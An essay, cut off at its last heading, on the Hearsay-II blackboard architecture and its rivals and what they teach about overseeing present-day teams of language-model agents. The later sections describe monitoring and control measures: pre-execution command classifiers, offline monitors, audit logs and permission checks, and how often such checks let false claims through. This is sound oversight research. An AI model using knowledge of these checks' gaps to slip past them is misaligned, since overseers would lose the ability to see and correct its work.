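# What early systems of cooperating AI experts teach about overseeing groups of AI models

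## The early projects, present-day groups of models, and what oversight requires

Some computer systems divide a problem among specialists, which are programs or models that each contribute one kind of expertise. Researchers in the United States built early systems of this kind in the 1970s to understand spoken English. One program worked on the sounds, others on words, grammar and meaning, and together they produced an interpretation of the sentence. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers extended the idea to programs that held the knowledge of human experts in a technical field. Developers now combine language models, software tools and specialist models in similar ways, and people have to supervise the result. These early researchers wrote at length about how their specialists shared work and where the sharing failed, so their papers are a natural place to look for guidance. It is less certain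 that the guidance still applies, because a language model is very different from a hand-written program that recognises syllables.

### Why speech seemed to need several kinds of knowledge

A recording of speech is not enough to determine which words the speaker used. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980), which describes one of the best-known early systems, traces the difficulty to two sources of error. First, speakers pause, repeat themselves and vary their pronunciation, and the room adds noise. Second, the listener, human or machine, makes further mistakes by applying an imperfect theory of how sounds map onto words. Uncertainties at one level multiply at the next. If a listener cannot tell "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", the phrase "tell Bob rings" has four possible readings, and the listener has to choose among them using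 grammar or the situation.

Early in the research, experimenters tested how well skilled readers could identify speech from its sound alone. Bill Woods of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) described the tests at a workshop in Washington in November 1975, recorded in Science Applications Inc's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). People transcribed speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of the energy at each frequency over time, without help from grammar or meaning. They got about 25 percent of the sounds wrong, even though they could name several candidates for each one. In a second set of tests, a computer searched the vocabulary for words that fitted these partial transcriptions, and the readers judged which words could go together. They identified 96 percent of the words, and almost all the remaining errors were confusions between "a" and "the".

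Woods used evidence from tape splicing to argue that speech sounds carry less information than they seem to, and that the readers' difficulty with spectrograms was not simply a lack of skill. Listeners find a single word cut from the middle of a recorded sentence harder to recognise than the same word spoken by itself. The readers' score in the second test showed that people could use vocabulary and meaning to make up for what the signal lacked, but it left open whether a program could do the same.

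The term "speech understanding" reflected this reliance on knowledge of language. Paxton (1977), in *A Framework For Speech Understanding*, reserved it for systems that rely heavily on constraints from grammar, meaning and context. IBM's work at the time had a different aim and relied little on such constraints, and it was usually called speech recognition. The constraints could be very strong. In the main test language for Hearsay-II, which had 1,011 words, the grammar allowed on average only 17 of them to follow any given word.

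### DARPA's programme and its targets

The money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, also known then as ARPA), which funds research for the US military. Speech appealed to the agency as a fast and effortless way to give a computer information. By Woods's account, people read aloud at least twice as fast as the record for typing. The agency first asked a group of experts whether they could build, within three years, a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that would handle any number of speakers and noisy input in real time. After a couple of days the experts said no, but they thought there was a good chance of success with five years and more modest goals.

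That group, under the computer scientist Allen Newell, published its goals in 1971. A system should accept connected speech, rather than single words separated by pauses, from many cooperative speakers of General American English. It could assume a quiet room, a good microphone and slight tuning for each speaker. The vocabulary was to be 1,000 words, with a highly artificial grammar and a narrow task. Semantic error had to be below 10 percent, so a system could get a word wrong if it still got the meaning of the request right. Processing could take a few times as long as the speech itself on a computer that executed 100 million instructions per second. The last goal was a demonstration in 1976, "with a moderate chance of success".

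BBN and Carnegie-Mellon University (CMU) each built complete systems, and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on another with the System Development Corporation. Haskins Laboratories, Sperry Univac and the Speech Communications Research Laboratory did supporting research. Haskins studied the physical sounds of speech.

The groups had the same goals but produced different designs, which Erman and colleagues attribute to what each group already knew. BBN had expertise in natural language and phonetics, and put most weight on the specialists for those subjects. SRI was interested in meaning and in discourse, the way sentences in a conversation depend on one another, so its grammar rules included procedures for working out what a phrase meant and what a pronoun referred to. CMU preferred to work on the organisation of whole systems. Erman and colleagues built the CMU system and may have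 had a simplified view of their rivals' work, but CMU's own record supports their account of CMU. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy counted 10 to 15 major design decisions with 3 to 10 workable options each, giving between a million and a hundred million possible systems. The choices affected one another and could not be assessed one at a time, so Reddy's group built a series of complete systems and threw most of them away.

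The choice of specialists partly reflected the skills of the people who happened to be in the group, so a subject that none of them knew well could easily end up with a weak specialist or none. This gap matters to anyone who inspects such a system later.

### Expert systems, and the wish to join them

An expert system is a program that reasons about a narrow field using knowledge taken from human experts, often in the form of rules. Two early examples were Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and Mycin, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. Both reflected the view, shared by Erman and colleagues, that a powerful problem solver needs a lot of knowledge about its subject and about which strategies work there. Earlier AI researchers had hoped that general search methods would solve problems in any field.

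A program built on that principle is useful in its field but nearly useless outside it, and practical problems often cross fields. A fault in a factory may involve electrical equipment, chemistry and the production schedule, and an organisation might have a separate program for each. Turning human experts' knowledge into rules took a long time, so connecting existing expert systems was more attractive than writing one large new one. Hearsay-II offered a possible pattern because its specialists cooperated through a blackboard, a shared, structured workspace where they posted partial results. By 1980 researchers had adapted its framework to interpreting data from several sensors, protein crystallography, image understanding and dialogue. Its builders expected many future systems to need similarly diverse sources of knowledge.

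| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Newell's study group publishes its targets, and DARPA's five-year programme begins |
| June 1972 | CMU demonstrates Hearsay-I, the first speech system with independent specialists and a blackboard |
| April 1974 | CMU demonstrates Dragon, which holds its knowledge of sounds, grammar and meaning in one network |
| November 1975 | Researchers and possible military users meet in Washington, with about a year of DARPA's programme left |
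| September 1976 | CMU demonstrates HARPY, the first system to meet the targets |
| 1980 | The builders of Hearsay-II publish their general account of it |
| 1980s and 1990s | Researchers link expert systems that separate teams had built |

### A present-day group of models

Present-day systems have new names for their parts. An orchestrator, which may be a model or an ordinary program, decides which specialist acts next and on what. Worker models carry out the tasks with tools such as databases, file editors and programs that run code, and another model often checks their work. Any group of models and tools that produces a joint result in this way can be called an ensemble, whether or not its members vote.

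*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran with 1,000 agents, which are language models that act in a loop and use tools. Their job was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a formal language that lets software verify a mathematical argument line by line. A lead agent, the orchestrator, was instructed to split the problem into parts and assign them to the 999 others. The team received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with 47 smaller results from an earlier proof that Anthropic's agents had written under a researcher's direction.

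Each agent worked on its own virtual machine with no internet access. It had a command line, a file editor, the Lean software and its own branch of a shared code repository. The agents coordinated through a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The database was important because the first attempts in the earlier project had failed when agents lost track of the state of the work. A grader tested each proof submitted to the main repository. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions offline. The team finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering it.

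The shared database clearly resembles a blackboard, but the agents are less like the early specialists, because they all ran the same model and differed only in their tasks. A system at Meta is closer to the older pattern. *The Thin Orchestrator* (Rath, Jindal and Verma, 2026) describes how the company automated adding new columns of data to its recommendation systems, a job that involves three code repositories and three programming languages. The first version was a single agent with all the relevant knowledge. In production it began to mix up what it knew about different subsystems, for example by applying one subsystem's naming conventions to another. The engineers replaced it with a 1,300-line program that passes work to 14 specialist agents, each with instructions for only one domain. One of the 14 handles validation. The program does no technical reasoning itself, and language models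 run only after it hands over a task.

The reason for dividing the work has changed, at least in this case. The speech researchers needed several specialists because none of their programs could do the whole job. Meta's engineers had one model that could plausibly do all of it, but they found it more reliable to use several copies and give each one less information.

The checking model can also come from another company. In a research feature described in Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program*, Anthropic's Claude reviews drafts by OpenAI's GPT before the user receives them. A second developer's model may catch mistakes that another copy of GPT would repeat, although models from different developers can share errors too.

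All of these arrangements divide roles fairly strictly, and some evidence suggests that present models need this. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

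### What oversight requires

Oversight means that people can see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. A system can make one of these possible without the others.

Seeing what a system did depends on a trace, the record of which specialist did what and from which inputs. Anthropic's proof experiment could supply a very full trace, since the repository and the database both held the agents' work. But a thousand agents running for 28.7 hours produce up to 28,700 agent-hours of work, and one person watching one agent at a time would need about 14 working years to get through it. In practice, people see what other programs select for them, so oversight also depends on how well those programs select.

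A person can judge a result only if checking it takes a realistic amount of effort for the task. Mathematics in Lean is unusually easy to check, because the computer verifies each step and the human reader mainly has to confirm that the formal statement expresses Fermat's theorem. A research report like those Claude reviews for Microsoft has no such checker. Its reader may have to go back to the sources, and may also want to know whether the reviewing model made anything worse.

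Correction depends on how early a problem is caught and how much of the affected work the correction reaches. The classifier in the proof experiment acted before a command ran, whereas an offline review can only find a harmful action afterwards. In an ensemble, one specialist's mistake may already have passed into the work of several others by the time somebody notices it, in which case fixing the original output is not enough. Fast exchanges between agents make this worse. Anthropic observes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient, and such exchanges strain that assumption.

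The builders of the early systems focused on performance rather than oversight. Reddy measured success by accuracy and response time, and was proud that a five-year forecast came true on schedule and within budget. Of the 1971 targets, only "graceful interaction" and the demand for natural adaptation by the user concern the person speaking to the system. None concerns a supervisor who might want to trace an answer or overrule a specialist. There was little need for such a target, because an error in Hearsay-II usually meant that the user got the wrong list of computer science abstracts.

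Lessons about oversight therefore have to be inferred from results that the researchers collected for other purposes. CMU's researchers could remove a specialist from Hearsay-II to measure how much it contributed, and a supervisor could do the same to find out which specialist an answer depends on. At BBN, people played the parts of components that nobody had programmed yet, and programs replaced them as the design became clearer. BBN did this to design a better system, but it also let a person do a specialist's job and see what information reached it.

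## The shared workspace: how Hearsay-II joined its specialists

The specialists in Hearsay-II had little direct contact and worked together through the blackboard, so an observer who could read it could follow most of their cooperation. Several groups have recently built blackboards for language models, in some cases because a shared record should make a joint result easier to audit. How much an observer can learn from such a record depends on its design, and the new systems differ a good deal from Hearsay-II and from one another.

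### Levels, hypotheses and knowledge sources

The blackboard was a data structure with seven levels, each describing the same recording in different units. The lowest level held measurements of the sound. The levels above it held, in order, short segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences, phrases, and, at the top, the query that the system sent to its database of abstracts.

Each entry on the blackboard was a hypothesis that a particular unit occurred in a particular part of the recording. *Hearsay-II* (Erman and Lesser, 1978) gives the example that the speaker said "today" between milliseconds 100 and 600. Each hypothesis had a label, a level, an estimated start and end time, and a credibility rating. Links connected it to the hypotheses that supported it, usually on the level below. Someone who wanted to know why a phrase was on the blackboard could follow the links down to its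 words, then their syllables, then the sounds.

The blackboard could hold competing hypotheses, which interpreted the same part of the recording in incompatible ways. The designers wanted this because a program that commits to one interpretation has to undo its later work if that interpretation is wrong.

Each specialist, which the builders called a knowledge source, consisted of a condition and an action. The condition described a situation on the blackboard in which the specialist could contribute, and the action made the contribution. The word specialist's condition was a new syllable hypothesis, and its action was to post words that contained the syllable. Neither part referred to any other specialist. When the syllable specialist posted a result, a monitoring program detected the change and added the word specialist to a list of waiting tasks, from which a scheduler chose. Because of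 this monitoring, changing the blackboard took 12 times as much computing as reading it. But the specialists read it 29 times for every change, so the monitoring took only about 4 percent of the total computing effort.

### Recognising one sentence

Erman and colleagues published a step-by-step record of the system recognising "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a question about who wrote the papers in a list. The audio lasted 2.25 seconds, and recognising it took 39 steps, most of which were a single action by one specialist.

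The first steps worked upwards from the sound. One specialist cut the recording into segments and estimated how well each segment matched 98 different speech sounds. Another grouped the segments into types of syllable. A third looked up these types in a pronunciation dictionary and posted the 90 words that fitted best. Only four were right: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". "Any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing.

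The ratings of single words were too unreliable for the system to choose among these candidates. The next specialist therefore looked for words that were next to each other in the recording and that the grammar allowed in that order. This was a strong test because the grammar allowed few words after any given one. The specialist posted four "islands" from which the search could spread: "are" at the start of the sentence (rated 97 out of 100), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). The first two were correct.

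Two more specialists then extended the islands. One used the grammar to list every word that could come next, and the other compared those words with the sound. After "are", the grammar allowed 292 words, and the comparison ruled out 277 of them. The highest-rated of the remaining 15 was "Reddy", at 85, while the correct word, "any", got 65.

The scheduler put off extending "are Reddy" and turned to the other islands. Of the 100 words that could come before "and Feldman", 24 survived the comparison, and "Feigenbaum" scored highest, with 80. The system had used the grammar to find a word that its search from the sound had missed. It made no progress with "eight" and dropped it. It then tried several words in front of "Feigenbaum and Feldman". The phrase with "by" scored 84, only just ahead of the phrases with "about", "cite" and "not", which each scored 83.

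To extend "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", the system needed another word in front of it. The search from "are" had already put "any" on the blackboard. The specialist that joined words to phrases attached "any" and found that it also ended an existing phrase, "are any". It checked the grammar and merged the two phrases into a complete sentence with a rating of 85. Both searches had used the same hypothesis, "any", so they met at that word without anyone having programmed them to.

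A stopping specialist first discarded several dozen partial phrases that were unlikely to beat the sentence. The search then tried alternatives such as "are Reddy cited by" for another 11 steps. None of them looked better, so the system accepted the sentence and turned it into a database query. Mergers like this one happened in about half of the runs with this grammar, and about 80 percent of these mergers produced a correct phrase.

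### Direct calls, messages and shared logs

BBN's speech system, HWIM (for "Hear What I Mean"), had similar specialists but connected them by direct calls. A control program called the grammar and word-matching specialists as subroutines, and the caller selected which data to pass. The specialists exchanged results in formats designed for those exchanges. To add a specialist, the programmers had to make it use an existing format or change the specialists that would work with it. BBN expected to do this rarely, because its trials with people standing in for the specialists had largely settled how the specialists would work together.

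SRI put the calls inside the grammar, where the procedures attached to each rule could call any other specialist. Its designers believed that purely indirect communication would waste "a large potential for mutual guidance". But they also kept all the word and phrase hypotheses in one shared structure, similar to the upper levels of a blackboard, so the two approaches overlapped. These descriptions of HWIM and the SRI system again come from their rivals, Erman and colleagues.

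Direct calls, as in HWIM, make it easy for a supervisor to find out which component requested a result, because each request is an explicit event. In Hearsay-II, a specialist ran because something on the blackboard had changed, so a supervisor would need a record of which change triggered which action. But Hearsay-II's results were easier to inspect than HWIM's because they were in one place and one format.

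Language model agents often use a third arrangement, message passing, in which one agent sends text to another. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *PatchBoard* that in long tasks the conversation mixes facts about the task with discussion and failed attempts at repair, and it is often unclear which statements the group has settled on. A later agent may then mistake an outdated plan or an unchecked observation for an established fact and build on it.

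A shared log, which every agent can read and add to, solves only part of this problem. Its entries are text in order of arrival, and nothing in the format separates a guess from a settled result or connects a conclusion to its evidence. A specialist in Hearsay-II could query the blackboard for every syllable hypothesis longer than 250 milliseconds and get an exact answer, while a reader of a log has to interpret each entry first. *Beyond Text-Passing*, a proposal for language model systems, argues that communication by text fundamentally limits consistency and auditability. It recommends a shared state with defined types of entry and an explicit graph of what depends on what. These are similar to Hearsay-II's levels and links.

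### What the builders learned about the workspace

Erman and Lesser's report, first presented in 1977, includes a retrospective on what worked. The clearest success was the uniform format. In January 1976 the system's specialists got only about 10 percent of sentences right with a 250-word vocabulary. The team developed and debugged an almost entirely new set within six months, and by the autumn the system got about 85 percent right with 1,000 words. The improvement came from the new specialists, especially the one that built word sequences, but the format made the change quick because programmers could rewrite one specialist without touching the rest.

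The blackboard also let the team write one set of display and debugging tools for all the specialists. Erman and Lesser list this as one of the blackboard's four main uses in the final version, alongside storing results, communication and supplying data to the scheduler. The tools were for programmers, but they were probably the closest thing Hearsay-II had to oversight tools.

A simulation of specialists running in parallel, based on an early version of the system, produced a more surprising result. Normally, a specialist locked the part of the blackboard it was using so that no other specialist could change it partway through. When the researchers turned the locks off, accuracy stayed the same, and the system could make effective use of 14 processors, up from between four and six. If a specialist used information that had just gone out of date, the change usually triggered it again and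 it corrected its result. This depended on specialists being able to run again with little computation and no side effects, which agents that send emails or edit files often can't do.

The blackboard was a poor place for a specialist's private work. An early version of the grammar specialist stored its half-finished analyses there, and it ran about 100 times faster once it used its own data structure. In the January version, specialists checked a predicted word by building up its match with the sound on the blackboard, piece by piece, in ten to a hundred separate actions. In the September version, a single specialist did the whole check internally and posted the result. The system became faster and simpler, but anyone reading the blackboard could no longer see the steps of the check.

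Erman and Lesser were also dissatisfied with the information attached to each hypothesis, which they called "very local" because it showed little about the hypothesis's place in the whole interpretation. A phrase might rest on one word that the system had fully checked, another it had partly checked and a third it had not checked at all. Several waiting tasks could concern that same phrase, yet there was no easy way to tell that they were related or how much each one mattered. A program could work this out by following the links, but keeping the answer up to date as the blackboard changed took a lot of computation. A human supervisor would have the same difficulty, because a person who found one wrong word would still have to follow the links to everything built on it.

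### Blackboards for language models

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a system in which agents discuss a question on a blackboard. The fixed roles are a planner, a critic, an agent that resolves conflicts, a "cleaner" that removes useless messages and a "decider" that gives the answer when it judges that the group has enough to answer. The system also creates experts for each question. In every round, a controlling model selects agents, and each selected agent reads the whole blackboard and adds a message. The agents have no other memory. After at most four rounds, the system takes the decider's answer or the answer most similar to all the others.

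The researchers used two open models, Llama-3.1-70b and Qwen-2.5-72b, and randomly assigned one to each agent. Over six sets of questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the blackboard system averaged 81.7 percent. ChatEval, an earlier system of debating agents, scored 80.6, and Qwen reasoning step by step on its own scored 80.1. A gain of 1.6 points over a single model is modest for such an elaborate system. On the harder mathematics test, the single model did better, with 76.4 percent against 72.8. When all the agents used Qwen, the blackboard system scored 78.6 on that test, which suggests that the weaker model had lowered the mixed group's score.

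On the mathematics test it used 4.7 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), while two systems that search for a good arrangement of agents before they start used 13.0 and 16.7 million. A simpler system of debating agents used only 2.2 million, but it scored lower.

This workspace is much less structured than Hearsay-II's. Its entries are messages in ordinary language, and the design does not give them levels, ratings or links to evidence. It is closer to a shared log with a moderator, although its creators took the name and the main idea from the older systems.

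Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), a group working with Google, used a blackboard for a narrower purpose, to find the right files in a large and disorganised collection of data. In the system they describe in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, each helper agent studies one group of files in advance. A main agent posts a request, such as a description of the columns it needs, without addressing it to anyone, and each helper decides whether it can contribute. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they identified every file the task required.

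The most useful comparison is with a version in which the main agent called helpers by name and gave them tasks. The two versions had the same kinds of agent and differed mainly in how they communicated, so comparing them is close to a modern test of the blackboard against direct calls. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blackboard version solved an average of 28.5 percent of the problems across three data science sets, and the direct version solved 24.0 percent. With Claude 4 Opus, the figures were 31.4 and 27.6 percent. In one problem, the direct version chose the wrong file and calculated 74, while the blackboard version found the right files and got the correct answer, 60.

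Salemi and colleagues attribute the gain to letting helpers volunteer, since a central agent cannot know exactly what each helper has in its files. That is plausible, but the blackboard version also cost 1.8 times as much per question. Both versions had a limit of ten actions. One blackboard request reached every helper at once, while the direct version had to call helpers individually. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra work, and a comparison at equal cost would help separate the two explanations.

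The helpers post their answers on a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that they do not influence one another. In Hearsay-II, the specialists were meant to build on one another's results, and the system assembled the sentence about Feigenbaum because one search found a word that another had posted. Google's design gives up that benefit, but a mistaken helper cannot mislead the others, and if two helpers agree, neither has copied the other.

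PatchBoard's structure is the closest of the three to the original. At the start of a task, one model, called the Architect, writes a plan that defines the workspace's fields, each worker agent's role, and which fields each worker may read and change. An ordinary program called the kernel then controls the workspace. A worker can change the workspace only by proposing a "patch", a list of changes to named fields. The kernel checks the patch's form and whether the worker has permission to change those fields. It then applies the patch to a temporary copy and updates the real workspace only if the result follows the plan's rules. Accepted changes trigger further workers, much as new hypotheses triggered knowledge sources.

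Zhang and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with 630 attempts per system. PatchBoard succeeded in 84.6 percent of attempts, compared with 61.6 percent for Flock, an existing blackboard framework, and 30.8 percent for LangGraph, a widely used framework that arranges agents in a graph. PatchBoard also used the fewest tokens per success, about 45,500, compared with 64,200 for Flock and 368,300 for LangGraph. The researchers had to choose a configuration for each rival framework, and a different one might have narrowed the gap. They also compared PatchBoard with two simpler blackboards of their own, which is more informative about the design. Both solved fewer tasks than PatchBoard. One of them stored its contents in a structured format but lacked the full set of checks.

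Workers had the highest success rate, at the lowest cost, under the tightest limit that the researchers tried on how much of the workspace a worker could read. Most specialists in Hearsay-II also dealt with only a few levels, usually two. Han and Zhang's agents read everything, which may be one reason their system benefits from a cleaner.

### What a supervisor can see

All four systems have a "blackboard", but the word covers quite different rules about who can read and change the contents.

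| System | What an entry is | Who can read it | Who can change the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | A hypothesis with a level, times, a rating and links | Any specialist | Any specialist |
| Han and Zhang | A message in ordinary language | All agents, except in private spaces for debate | Selected agents add messages and the cleaner deletes them |
| Salemi and colleagues | A request or an answer | Helpers read requests, and only the main agent reads answers | The main agent posts requests and helpers post answers |
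| PatchBoard | A value in a defined field | Workers with permission to read that field | Only the kernel, after checking a worker's proposal |

Hearsay-II's format would have helped a person locate certain errors. Suppose the system had wrongly settled on a sentence beginning "Are Reddy". The blackboard would have shown "Reddy" with a rating of 85 and "any" with 65 in the same part of the recording. A supervisor could have concluded that the fault probably lay in how the system matched words to sounds, because the grammar allowed both words.

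The blackboard would not have shown why "Reddy" scored 85, because a specialist calculated the score internally. The word-finding specialist also kept a private store of candidates that it had considered but not posted. The specialist that checked predicted words searched this store, so some information passed between specialists without appearing on the blackboard. The experience with the grammar specialist suggests that private work is hard to avoid, since requiring specialists to do all their work on the blackboard would have made at least one of them 100 times slower. In a language model system, the corresponding private work is whatever the model does before it writes its message or patch.

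Deletion is easier to control. In the final version of Hearsay-II, specialists added new hypotheses instead of revising old ones. As a side effect, the system never deleted any, so all 86 wrong words were still there at the end. The cleaner in Han and Zhang's system removes messages from the workspace, so a supervisor who reads it afterwards may miss a correct objection that was discarded. When the researchers had the cleaner mark messages without removing them, scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points, at most eight questions out of 500 on the mathematics test. Even that small loss seems avoidable, because the system could hide deleted messages from the agents and keep a copy for people.

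PatchBoard keeps such a copy. Its log records each accepted patch with the worker that proposed it, the event that triggered the worker and a digital fingerprint of what the worker was shown. It also records each rejected patch and the reason for the rejection. A supervisor can reconstruct every state of the workspace without running the models again, which matters because a model may give a different answer the second time. The system in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (Bai, 2026) goes further by enforcing rules about what a worker read as well as what it wrote. It rejects compromised patches that use hidden sources, which is useful because an entry can look proper and still rest on information that the worker should not have used.

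None of this establishes that an entry is true. Zhang and colleagues inserted 200 faults of each of several kinds into PatchBoard and the two simpler blackboards. PatchBoard blocked every badly formed patch and every attempt to change a field without permission, while the structured blackboard let through 52 percent of the unauthorised changes. But PatchBoard accepted 43 percent of the false claims, because a false claim can have the right form and come from a worker with the right permissions. The simpler blackboards accepted 66 and 70 percent. In a separate test of answering questions from evidence, PatchBoard was about as accurate as the other systems.

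The researchers warn that an auditable record may create false confidence, and they recommend human review of changes with serious consequences. The log can speed up that review by showing who made a claim and what evidence the worker received, but the reviewer must still read the evidence and decide whether it supports the claim.

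## Control: deciding which specialist acts next

While Hearsay-II worked on a sentence, its list of waiting tasks often held more than 200 entries. Erman and Lesser considered running every task as it came up, but the competing hypotheses would have multiplied too fast for that to be practical. The system therefore had to choose which tasks to run. Control means deciding which specialist acts, what it acts on, and when the work stops.

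A system can get one of these decisions wrong and the others right. It may run the grammar specialist at a sensible moment but on the wrong phrase, or search well and stop just before it would have found the answer. A supervisor can also intervene in each decision differently, by blocking a specialist, giving it something else to work on or ending the run.

### How Hearsay-II chose

Each specialist's condition and action were separate programs, and both had to wait on the list to be run. A change on the blackboard added only the condition to the list. When the condition ran, it searched the blackboard for hypotheses that the action could use. If it found any, it added the action to the list with two descriptions. The stimulus frame was the set of hypotheses that had satisfied the condition, for example one particular syllable. The response frame described, in a standard form, what the action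 would probably change, for example that it would add words around that syllable in the recording.

These descriptions let the scheduler compare actions before running them. It needed no built-in knowledge of any specialist, so programmers could replace a specialist without rewriting the scheduler. In each cycle it took the task with the highest priority, ran it to completion, and updated the list to reflect changes on the blackboard.

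The priority was an estimate of how much a task would help to recognise the whole sentence. Hayes-Roth and Lesser described the method in *Focus of Attention in the Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System* (1977). The calculation used the two frames and a running summary of the blackboard, which recorded the rating and length of the best hypotheses at each level and in each part of the recording. It also recorded how much processing had been done since those hypotheses appeared. If a phrase had a high rating but no specialist had built it into something larger, the system could lower its confidence in that phrase and try elsewhere.

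The sentence about Feigenbaum and Feldman shows why the rating alone was not enough. The scheduler preferred "Feigenbaum" to the higher-rated "Reddy" because "Feigenbaum" covered 0.78 seconds of the recording, three times as much as "Reddy". A good match over a long stretch is less likely to be an accident. A supervisor who saw only the ratings would have thought the scheduler had made a mistake.

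Erman and colleagues call this control opportunistic, meaning that the system picks each step according to which data and methods look best at the time. As a useful result, the search widened or narrowed without special instructions. When several hypotheses had similar ratings, the tasks that would extend them had similar priorities and ran close together, so the system put off choosing between them until it had more evidence. When one hypothesis had a clearly higher rating, the system mostly followed it.

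The scheduler did not contain all of the control, however. Two "policy" specialists produced no interpretations of their own and only regulated others. One set how many words the word specialist should post in each part of the recording, and could change the number if the search stalled. With a trivial change, this policy specialist would request words only at the beginning of the recording, which forced the rest of the search to run from left to right. The change would not appear in the scheduler's code, so someone inspecting only that code would miss it.

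Choosing the next specialist, which meant maintaining the list and calculating priorities, took only about 5 to 7 percent of the processing in a run.

### When to stop

Hearsay-II followed promising leads and left others unexplored, so the first complete sentence it built was not always the best one it could have built. The stopping specialist therefore checked every unfinished phrase. It used the ratings of words in the parts of the recording that the phrase did not yet cover to estimate whether the finished phrase could rate higher than the complete sentence. If not, it discarded the phrase. When no unfinished phrases remained, the system accepted the highest-rated complete sentence.

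A run could also end because it had used up its allotted time or memory, limits the researchers set from earlier runs on similar sentences. The system then selected several highly rated phrases, favouring long ones that overlapped little, and the specialist for meaning assembled the most consistent interpretation it could from them. Both endings led to a database query and a list of abstracts for the user, and the list would not show whether the system had recognised a whole sentence or guessed from fragments. A person deciding how far to trust the answer therefore needs to know why the run stopped.

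BBN's system, HWIM, could avoid this guesswork. Under one of its control strategies, called shortfall density scoring, the first complete sentence the system found was certain to be the highest-rated one it could construct for that recording. The strategy compared each partial phrase's score with a ceiling, the best score that any words could reach in the same stretch of sound, and worked first on the phrases that fell least below the ceiling relative to their length. The guarantee required that no phrase ever score above the ceiling. HWIM's designers could rely on this because they knew that their word-matching specialist never gave a predicted word a higher rating than the best word the first scan had found in the same place. Hearsay-II's scheduler had no information about particular specialists, so it could not make such an assumption.

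The guarantee prevents errors caused by stopping the search too soon, but a system may have to search much more to provide it. It also covers only ratings, so if the specialists rate a wrong sentence highest, HWIM's strategy will always find that sentence. In the final tests of 1976, HWIM misunderstood 56 percent of sentences and used about 500 million instructions per second of speech. Hearsay-II, tested on an easier language, misunderstood 9 percent and used 85 million. These figures do not isolate the effect of control, because HWIM was tested with a much less restrictive grammar and three speakers whose voices it had not been tuned to. They do show that a system can have a proven guarantee about its search and still misunderstand most sentences.

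### Two experiments on the order of work

Hayes-Roth and Lesser tested the scheduler's contribution by comparing the system with a version that did not rank tasks. In each cycle, the unranked version ran every condition the blackboard had triggered, then every action those conditions had produced. Its word-by-word error rate was 48 percent. With the scheduler, the rate fell to 29 percent, and the system needed less than half the processing time.

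Ranking saved time and also improved accuracy, even though both versions had the same specialists. Accuracy probably improved because the unranked version spent much of its allowance on poor hypotheses and had to answer before it had properly developed the good ones. If so, control affects the quality of an answer whenever resources are limited, even if the specialists stay the same.

Another experiment tested where the search should begin. Hearsay-II normally started from its multiword islands, wherever they lay in the recording, and had an error rate of 33 percent. A left-to-right version, which started from single words at the beginning of the sentence, had an error rate of 53 percent. On the sentences that both versions recognised, the island method used 70 percent as much processing time. The 33 percent here should not be compared with the 29 percent in the other test, because the two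 experiments used different test material and different stages of the system.

In experiments at SRI and BBN, by contrast, some forms of left-to-right search did better than starting from islands. Erman and colleagues think this was because SRI and BBN used single words as islands, and ratings of single words were much less reliable than ratings of word sequences. Hearsay-II also did worse when it started from single-word islands. This explanation is convincing, but it weakens the original comparison a little, because the left-to-right version of Hearsay-II had also started from single words. Some of its 20-point disadvantage may have come from weaker starting points rather than the search direction.

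### Why the 1976 redesign restricted the scheduler

In the January 1976 version, specialists at every level could react as soon as a new hypothesis appeared. The September version instead identified all the segments of sound, then all the syllables, then a selection of words, and only then let the scheduler choose freely.

The builders made this change because free-running control had done harm at the lower levels, where ratings were too inaccurate to guide a search. Even at the level of words, the first scan found only about 75 percent of the words the speaker had said, and a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among about 20 competitors. A scheduler that pursues the top-rated candidate will then usually pursue a wrong one, so it is better to process the whole recording once and postpone the choice.

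Free-running control also made the specialists more complicated. New information could arrive at any time and contradict a specialist's earlier decision, so the specialist needed extra code to notice the conflict and revise the decision and whatever had followed from it. Erman and Lesser concluded that this effort was worthwhile only if the system had some reliable results to start from and there was a good reason not to examine every alternative, either because each took a lot of computation to evaluate or because there were too many.

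Accuracy then rose sharply, to about 85 percent of sentences, while processing fell from 85 to 60 million instructions per second of speech. But the team had also replaced nearly all the specialists, and nobody measured the effect of the new control by itself. The two changes also depended on each other. The new specialist that built word sequences supplied the reliable islands that opportunistic control needed, and without it the scheduler would have had little more information than before.

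An orchestrator for a team of language models has the same problem as the January system if it reads a few early results, immediately sends all its agents after the most promising one, and those results are unreliable. The system that Salemi and colleagues built for finding data files partly avoids this because its helpers study all the files in advance. This takes more work at the start, but the choice of which files to look at then doesn't depend on one early guess.

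### Moving control into the open

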